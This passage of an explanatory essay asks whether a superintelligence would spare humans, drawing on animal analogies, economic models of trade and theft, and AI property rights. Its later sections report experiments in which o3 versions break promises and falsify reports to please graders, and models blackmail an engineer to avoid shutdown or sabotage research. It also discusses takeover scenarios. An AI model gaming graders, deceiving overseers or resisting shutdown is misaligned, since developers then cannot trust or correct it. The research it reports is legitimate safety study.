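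A small motive might fail if the AIs were impatient or racing one another. Earth would be nearly everything they had at the beginning, so a month's delay could be a serious handicap in a race even if it made almost no difference in the long run. They might also never get around to acting on the motive, just as most people would agree to spare a beetle on the pavement but few watch for one. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these take few resources.

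A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AIs would care even a little. Levin, writing on LessWrong in 2026, recalled how much discussion Greenblatt's estimate had provoked. One detailed reply put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 percent, partly because a discovery that overturned an AI's picture of the world might also overturn its goals. These figures are judgements, and much of the gap between them comes from how surprising each writer finds it that humans turned out kind.

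### How much one case can change an estimate

A small calculation makes this disagreement clearer. Suppose someone wants to know what share of powerful minds are at least slightly kind and, before considering humans, guesses 1 percent. Statisticians often describe such a guess with a Beta distribution, which has a mean (here 1 percent) and a weight, n, the number of observed cases the guess is worth. After seeing one kind mind, the estimate becomes

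(0.01n + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

| Weight of the first guess (n) | Estimate after one kind mind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |

Someone whose guess has a weight of 1 had little basis for it, and after one observation they consider every share of kind minds from 0 to 100 percent about equally likely. If the weight is 100, they were already fairly sure that kind minds are rare, and the observation barely changes their estimate.

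Christiano reasons like someone with a light prior, because he thinks nobody knows enough about possible minds to be confident beforehand. Soares and Yudkowsky have a heavy prior, based on how many different goals a mind could have. Humans' treatment of animals can't settle which weight is right, but it does affect whether humans count as a kind case. Counting humans as half a case, because they protect some animals and mistreat others, would lower the first figure in the table from about 50 to 25 percent.

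It may seem that there is far more than one case, since people have dealt with thousands of species. But the same kind of mind made all those decisions. A thousand rulings by one judge reveal a lot about that judge and little about other judges. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number of cases = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of observations and ρ is how strongly they resemble one another because they share a source. With 1,000 species and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 2. More species hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Different human cultures add some variety, but they share a brain and an evolutionary history.

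Humans may not belong to the same population of minds as AI, either. If there is only a 10 percent chance that humans are a fair guide to AI, and the estimate otherwise stays at 1 percent, even someone with the lightest prior in the table ends up at

0.1 × 50.5% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 6%

That is a low estimate, but still far above one in a thousand.

### Mothers, conquerors and dogs

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several reference classes for superhuman AI and acknowledged that nothing like it has existed before. Humans' treatment of animals is only one possible reference class, and others suggest different outcomes.

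Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare AI and humans to a mother and her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his proposal that developers give AI a "maternal instinct". According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

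Parents make enormous sacrifices for babies, though a new mother often doesn't know why her baby is crying. She cares first and learns what it wants because she cares, and evolution gave her that concern because the baby carries her genes. The example supports the hypothesis that concern comes before understanding. Hinton's proposal fits this hypothesis, since he wants developers to build the concern in. He said in 2025 that most AIs built this way would choose to keep the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. In October 2026 he questioned whether the instinct would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), which covers the same event, contrasts the mother with a tiger cub that grows up and eats its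 owners.

Conquest shows that even between humans, understanding can serve harm as well as help. In *The Conquest of America* (1982), Tzvetan Todorov argued that Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs largely because he understood them well. His interpreter, Malinche, helped him learn which peoples resented Aztec rule, and he recruited them as allies. In Todorov's view, Cortés also understood Indigenous Americans better than Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who spent decades defending them.

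Conquerors are a biased sample of powerful people, however, because powerful people who prefer to leave their neighbours alone don't become conquerors. India could easily take over North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants drive visitors away with arrows, but it forbids outsiders to land there. That is close to what Carlsmith means by respecting boundaries, although India gives up little by leaving a small island alone.

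Dogs are the best example of what Soares fears. People love dogs and understand them unusually well, and dogs far outnumber wild wolves. But breeders have reshaped them to suit human taste. Many bulldogs struggle to breathe, and in a British survey published in 2010, more than 80 percent of bulldog litters were delivered by caesarean section. The breeders cared about their dogs but also wanted them to have flat faces, so the harm didn't come from indifference.

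The comparison with dogs can also be reversed, with AI as the dog and people as the breeders. Breeders made dogs friendly by breeding the friendliest in each generation, and AI developers similarly reward models for being helpful. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that training will leave an AI with a little kindness. But breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and dogs never became intelligent enough to prevent those corrections.

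## Trade, communication and usefulness between humans and animals

Bulldogs could not object to their breeders' plans or offer the breeders anything in return for changing them. Animals can't make agreements or explain what they want, but people will be able to do both with an AI. If animals' inability to do these things explains most of how people treat them, then that treatment is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat people.

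### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) disputes a common answer to the suggestion that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, which is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this answer wrongly assumes that ants have nothing people want, or that people could simply take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into cracks, and people can't force them to do this work.

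She estimates the cost of hiring ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, so perhaps $5 would attract them. Judging by how fast ants strip a carcass, a colony could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor in a day. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even a simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house, would help both sides. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. She doubts it would matter if an AI had many ideas beyond human understanding, since an offer to spare people who move out of the way is simple enough to understand. But she accepts that the comparison is worse for people in one respect,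 because AI may eventually do everything people can, while people can't do many of the things ants can.

How much talking would help an animal depends on what people want from it. People want rats to go away, so if the rats in the earlier example could promise to leave the grain store in return for a daily dish of grain, even an owner with no concern for them (λ = 0) would agree, provided the grain cost less than poison. But people want pigs for their meat, and a pig would probably not agree to that whatever it was offered. Scientists found out what hens wanted without any shared language, and most egg producers kept their cages anyway. A hen's refusal to lay until she got a nest would have been much harder for producers to ignore than a request for one, which would have told them little they couldn't have read in a journal.

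### Taking, replacing and breeding

The stronger party may prefer to take what it wants even when it could negotiate. Slaves in the American South could talk, plan and keep promises, but their owners forced them to work instead of hiring them. Knowing an animal's signals can also help people deceive it. For example, people make ant poison smell like food so that the ants will carry it back to their nest.

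Another option is to change what the weaker party wants. Dogs can learn dozens of words and will do tricks for a biscuit, which is a kind of trade. But owners seldom need such trades, because breeders turned wolves into animals that are eager to please.

The stronger party may also replace the weaker one with something more useful. A reader of Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an AI that kept people only as infrastructure would eventually phase them out, because human bodies are the best tool for very few goals. Another reader replied that AI still depended on people for everything, and that nobody had explained how that would change. A third suggested that gut bacteria were a better comparison than ants, since people feed them and need their help with digestion.

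Economists answer the worry about replacement with the principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because doing so frees time for surgery. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still gain by leaving some work to them.

But the secretary needs food and somewhere to live. Suppose one person does 10 units of work a day, and the land that supports them would yield 1,000 if the AI covered it with machines. Trade is then worth at most 10 units a day to the AI, while taking the land is worth 1,000. Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than ignoring each other, but not that it is better than taking the resources the other side needs to live.

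### Birds that lead people to honey

People have something like trade with a few wild animals. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) reports only two kinds of cooperation still active in which both sides coordinate their behaviour, one with honeyguides in Africa and one with dolphins.

The greater honeyguide is a small bird that eats beeswax but can rarely get at it alone. A honey-hunter calls, and the bird chatters in reply and flies towards a bees' nest. The hunter quietens the bees with smoke, opens the nest and takes the honey, and the bird eats wax left behind. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in experiments in Mozambique, the local hunters' traditional call raised the chance of finding a nest this way from about a sixth to more than half.

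The bird and the hunter get their rewards at the same place on the same day, so neither has to keep a promise for long. But *To Bees or Not to Bees* notes that hunters sometimes leave no reward and birds sometimes stop guiding before they reach a nest. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2014 that Hadza hunters in Tanzania often bury or burn the leftover wax to keep the bird hungry enough to guide them again. The Hadza depend on the honeyguide and understand it well, and they use that understanding to give it less food.

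These partnerships lapse when people get honey or sugar elsewhere, for example by keeping bees or buying it from a shop. According to van der Wal and colleagues, honeyguides in many parts of Africa still try to guide people who no longer know how to follow, or no longer want to. Where people stopped responding generations ago, the birds reportedly seldom guide. They lose a good food source but can still feed themselves by going back to eating mostly insects.

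The practice can persist for reasons other than usefulness. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers and found that following honeyguides was still common there, mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle.

### Fishing with dolphins

In Laguna, on the southern coast of Brazil, fishers and wild bottlenose dolphins have caught mullet together for more than 140 years, according to ANU's *Fishing in tandem brings benefits for people and dolphins*. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the fish. The dolphins drive a school towards the shore, and when one of them dives suddenly or slaps the water, the fishers throw their nets. The nets break up the school, which makes individual fish easier for the dolphins to catch.

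*Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism* (Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge, 2023) measured what fishers and dolphins gain from fishing together. PBS's *When wild dolphins help humans fish, both benefit* reports that fishers were 17 times more likely to catch something when dolphins were present, and caught nearly four times as much. Dolphins that cooperated had a 13 percent higher survival rate than those that didn't. This may be because dolphins that didn't cooperate drowned more often in illegal nets elsewhere in the lagoon, in which case much of the dolphins' benefit comes from avoiding other people's nets.

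Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, found that fishers' success depended more on coordinating with dolphins than on how many mullet there were. They counted the fish with sonar over 14 days because fishers and dolphins might both gather when mullet are plentiful, which would make cooperation look more useful than it is. However, *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* warns that the partnership may become one-sided when fish are scarce.

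Similar partnerships have ended badly for the animals when newcomers lacked the human partners' reasons to spare them. Van der Wal and colleagues describe how European settlers killed a dolphin at Moreton Bay in Australia, after which the other dolphins reportedly stopped cooperating. At Twofold Bay, orcas helped people hunt whales for nearly a century, until settlers killed two orcas and many of the rest left. In Myanmar, people who fish illegally with electricity have depleted the fish and contributed to a decline in the dolphins that help traditional fishers.

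### Horses after the engine

People understood horses as well as they understood any other animal, depended on them and often loved them. Henry Bergh founded America's first animal protection society in 1866, partly because he had seen drivers beat their horses. The society soon had an ambulance for injured horses.

People still needed horses after early machines arrived. Railways even created more work for them, because goods had to be hauled from the station. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but farmers replaced them with tractors and trucks, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

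Feeding American horses also took roughly 90 million acres around 1915, about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Tractors freed that land for crops that farmers could sell. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which every British horse could have kept its job, but that this wage became too low to pay for the horse's feed.

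Most of the decline probably came from farmers breeding fewer foals. The number of horses in America fell by just under 5 percent a year on average. If horses live for about 20 years, roughly one in twenty dies each year, so a herd that stopped breeding would shrink at about that rate. But owners also sold many horses for slaughter, even though people were fond of them. From the 1920s, a factory in Rockford, Illinois, canned horse meat as dog food.

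Some people did make sacrifices for horses that were no longer useful. After the First World War, the British Army sold thousands of its horses in Egypt, where many ended up in poor condition, hauling loads. In the 1930s Dorothy Brooke, an Englishwoman living in Cairo, raised money to buy about 5,000 of them. Most were so old and worn out that she had them put down to spare them further suffering.

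Horses later became popular again, this time mainly for pleasure. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the United States had 7.2 million in 2017. Owners kept about 3.1 million for recreation, and only about half a million were working animals. Many pleasure horses live better than a cab horse did, but there are far fewer of them, and they depend on people continuing to enjoy riding. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007, but dealers have since sent large numbers of unwanted horses to slaughter in Canada and Mexico.

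Protection that depends on usefulness can therefore disappear even when people understand the animal and care about it as much as before. In the earlier model, the engine reduced V, the owner's gain from keeping a horse, and most owners' concern was too small to make up the difference. A smaller population doesn't necessarily harm horses, since a foal that nobody breeds doesn't suffer. But people would object if an AI treated humanity the same way.

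### An economic model of trade and theft

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about self-interest. Thompson models a misaligned superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes humanity's protections from the model one by one.

At first, governments can punish theft, and doing so costs people less than letting it happen. The AI expects punishment, so it trades. Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to territory that a rival AI controls. It then takes only part of their zinc, to stop them leaving. If there are no rivals, it still does better by taxing people than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. It prefers to tax when

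δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets this year if it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T is what it gets each year if it collects a tax instead. The discount factor, δ, is how much one unit next year is worth to the AI today. If S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, the AI chooses the tax when δ is at least 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Otherwise it ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

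The model assumes that T is greater than s, meaning that people who keep their land and tools are worth more to the AI than whatever it can get after robbing them. If the AI could replace people with machines that yielded 50 a year, s would be 50 and taking everything would be better for the AI, however patient it was. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in simple tasks, but farmers replaced horses with machines even though horses could still pull ploughs.

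Thompson also expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it need not die. But Colin Clark's work on whales showed that patience depends on what else an owner can do with the proceeds. Suppose an AI could double its resources every year by building more factories. A unit of zinc next year would then be worth only half a unit now, so δ would be 0.5, which is too low for the tax in the example. Even an immortal AI might take everything at once if it were growing that fast.

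Even an AI that kept people productive might not treat them well. Thompson suggests that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. Farmers look after their hens for the same reason, but still crowd them into cages when that is more profitable. People, unlike hens, could resist by refusing to work, but this threat would be effective only while the AI needed their work.

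The model is less informative about an AI that doesn't need anything from people. Thompson suggests that people might offer such an AI something in return for doing less damage, but they would need to have something it wanted.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

A horse that had pulled a plough for 15 years owned nothing when a tractor replaced it. People, however, can own land and shares, which might support them even after their work has lost its value. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would respect people's property to protect their own.

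In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argues for letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own things. If AIs then robbed humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be next, and would have less reason to work or invest. He compares this to the other 49 states changing the law to take Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars. They could do it, but everyone else's property would then seem less safe. Assadi says Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent when the Bolsheviks seized most of the country's land and industry after 1917.

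In an earlier, related proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting AIs make contracts and own property would allow humans and AIs to gain from many small trades instead of trying to destroy each other. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's proposal doesn't rely on that assumption, so it could protect people even if they were as obsolete as the horse.

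Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights. It might also fail if AIs settled on a rule that only AIs can own things. Assadi guesses that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction would be about 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

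In the interview, host Daniel Filan tested the argument on pigs. By its logic, people should spare pigs so that stronger beings will later spare people, but people don't. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives, so they offer nothing in return, and that most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat them the way people treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan pointed out that even most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians. Assadi agreed, and wondered about giving up meat again.

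People have had secure property for centuries while taking what they liked from animals, because everyone could see that the rule for pigs didn't apply to people. AIs might draw a similar line between themselves and humans. Assadi's best reply is that older AIs would also fear becoming obsolete, and so wouldn't want a rule that let others rob the obsolete. Humans, unlike animals, would also start out with property rights.

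But starting inside it may not be enough. The Cherokee had adopted American farming methods, set up a similar government and signed treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's administration still forced them off their land. Assadi considers this irrational, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. Yet the removal didn't undermine property among the settlers. Georgia had already begun giving away Cherokee land by lottery in 1832, and the winners could farm or sell it like any other land.

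## Tests of whether AI systems act on interests they understand

Trade and property rights might protect people even from an AI that didn't care about them. Experiments can partly answer whether an AI will care, because researchers can change what a language model believes people want and then see what it does, which they could not do with a rat-catcher's beliefs about rats.

A company first trains a language model to predict human writing, which contains a great deal about what people want and fear. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, but is often a program, such as a set of tests that the model's code has to pass.

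Training lets people select for AI behaviour they like, an influence animals never had over humans. But a model can score well either by caring about what people want or by working out what the grader rewards, and both usually lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, a farmer who treats a lame cow to keep her producing milk looks the same as one who treats her out of pity.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

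*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated these motives by having the grader reward the opposite of what the people wanted. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during one training run, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

They could have described the disagreement in the model's instructions, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So they changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders want single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The documents never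 showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then measured

gap = D₁ − D₂

where D₁ is how often the model uses double quotation marks when the grader wants them and the leaders don't, and D₂ is how often it uses them when the leaders want them and the grader doesn't. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They did this for three harmless points of coding style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European Union law. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their preferences among the other three parties changed much less. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

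In an experiment on honesty, some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
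|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had also broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before this extra training, so learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty made almost no difference when the grader favored something else. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalled that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure. It concluded that it would fail the tests if it kept its word, so it made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could achieve its goal by falsifying reports to a regulator.

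The late version understood the leaders' wishes but did not accommodate them. This doesn't prove complete indifference, because the method compares two parties, and the model may have given the leaders' wishes some weight but the grader's more. Later versions were also more capable, but greater understanding may not have caused the change, since the training that made them more capable also rewarded them for satisfying graders.

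To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model to please either the grader, the users or the leaders, and tested whether they could use the gap to tell the copies apart. They mostly could, although the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained them. On one point of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the first cheating model, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the second, compared with 2.

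All the evidence of a trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3. The invented documents may have made some parties more persuasive than others, but that can't easily explain why the gap grew from earlier to later versions. The researchers also had to adjust their method many times before it worked, so a small gap in another model might only mean the method had failed.

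*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a later framework from researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, suggests why such a habit might spread. It describes mathematically how training makes some traits more common, and predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. Pleasing the grader is one of these. Christiano hoped that training might leave an AI with a little kindness, but it could instead make an AI good at seeming kind to its grader.

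### Teaching the reasons

Other experiments show that developers can change how a model acts on what it knows. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario. The model learns from company emails that the engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it did these things 22 percent of the time in scenarios that gave it an incentive to. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

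In the best training material, which was less like the test, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice but is never tempted itself. A small set of these conversations cut the rate to about zero, and the model also did better in a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

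The models that chose blackmail knew what the engineer wanted. One noted that using the affair might count as blackmail, then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. After training on the advice, the model considered the same option and rejected it as manipulative and a violation of privacy. The training seems to have given the engineer's interests more weight without changing what the model knew about them. This training resembles the Riverside ethics classes, which gave students a moral argument as well as facts about farms.

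Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though none of the stories was aimed at the blackmail test. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But good behaviour depended partly on the character the model was playing. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Here the stronger party's role affected how it behaved, unlike in Herzog's building, where a mouse's treatment depended on its own role.

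OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from an approach similar to Anthropic's. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored similarly on realistic tests to models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI used different documents and models from Anthropic, so both results could be right.

Anthropic's researchers are cautious too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which is the pressure Højmark's group studied.

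### How language models judge animals

How models treat animals is another test, since developers have mostly trained them to avoid harming people. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT models did not reject practices that treat animals worse because of their species. Instructing the models to avoid this bias only partly helped.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but rated only 34 percent morally wrong. More capable models did not consistently rate more statements wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 30 percent morally wrong, while its successors 3.7 and 4 rated 19 and 21 percent morally wrong.

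Every statement in the benchmark was speciesist, so a model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100 percent. Recognising a statement as speciesist is also different from knowing what a pig wants. The moral judgements are more informative because they follow human custom closely. The models condemned 49 percent of statements about fur but only 28 percent of those about meat, and they condemned the use of rabbits far more often than the use of sheep.

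The models also ranked cats, dogs and dolphins above farm animals. Researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along 59 percent of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95 percent of the time. The sample was small, the models date from 2024, and some refusals may reflect a general rule against offensive text. Still, people may discount pigs' minds so they can keep eating them, whereas language models have no such habit to protect and probably picked up the ranking from human writing.

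The models' answers to questionnaires designed for people were more mixed. They agreed less than Americans did that, for example, humans may use animals however they want. But when asked which one of two sinking boats they would rescue, they nearly always chose one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed.

A third questionnaire suggests that models may favour people over dogs because people are cleverer. In it, one dose of medicine could save either a human or a chimpanzee. When the two had equal mental abilities, none of the seven models had a preference, whereas human respondents favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee. The question drew attention to mental ability, which may have exaggerated its effect, and the questionnaires may have been in the models' training data. But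 if models do favour people for being cleverer, by the same principle they would favour a superintelligence over people.

### Would concern for animals protect people?

Some people hope to make AI safer by teaching it to care about all weaker beings. *Moral patienthood*, a script for an educational video, argues that an AI with a general instinct to care for sentient creatures would be more likely to care about humans once it had surpassed them. It quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. His priorities include "mercy towards other species" because he thinks such moralities might, by symmetry, improve humanity's own chances.

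In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that a superintelligence might adopt something like Good's Meta-Golden Rule for its own benefit, treating people well in the hope that its more powerful successors would treat it well. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle, but equally high confidence in another, that beings with less sentience receive fewer rights and resources, and acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the paper's list of principles.

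The advice experiments make the proposal more plausible, since they show that moral training can carry over to situations the training didn't cover. But concern for one species may not extend to another. The models that refused to discuss eating a dog were often willing to discuss eating a pig, and nobody can be sure whether a superintelligence would see people as more like dogs or more like pigs.

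Concern for animals might also turn an AI against what people want. People slaughter 80 billion land animals each year. An AI that gave each of those deaths a hundredth of the weight of a human death would count them as 800 million human deaths, more than ten times the number of people who die each year. It might then regard people roughly as New Zealand's conservationists regard stoats, which they kill to protect native birds. *Moral patienthood* gives a milder example, in which someone asks an AI for a chicken recipe. The AI could supply it, refuse, or quietly halve the amount of chicken, and a more powerful system might plan how to steer humanity away from eating chicken altogether.

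Developers could try to avoid this by also teaching an AI to respect people's choices, as Carlsmith's idea of niceness requires. The AI could then argue against factory farming without forcing anyone to stop. Researchers would still need to test the proposal directly, for example by training one copy of a model on stories about kindness to animals and another on unrelated stories, then comparing how each treats people who stand in the way of its goals.

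### From present models to a superintelligence

Researchers disagree about how well even current models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most of them were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs writing reports that convince reviewers that unfinished work is done. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly that kind of cheating.

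Bad behaviour in a test tells us more than good behaviour. The late version of o3 shows that an AI can know what its developers want and do something else, but a model that keeps its promise may care about honesty or may just expect someone to check. In one of Højmark's examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and gave the user's preferred answer. A superintelligence that had escaped human control would have no checks to pass, and nobody can safely test in advance how it would behave.

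In 2025 Djallel Bouneffouf and colleagues proposed a "Shepherd Test" that would more closely resemble a superintelligence's position relative to humans. It would put an AI in charge of less intelligent agents and examine whether it cares for them, manipulates them or uses them up while pursuing its own survival and goals. So far the test is only a concept and has produced no results.

Existing tests also provide little evidence about slight kindness, because they make a model choose between keeping its word and completing the task. An AI that breaks a promise when keeping it means failure might still keep one that barely lowers its score. Researchers could measure this with a design like that of the nest experiments, in which doors became harder and harder to open. Keeping the promise would lower the model's score by 1 percent at first, then 10 percent, then half, until the model stopped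 keeping its word.
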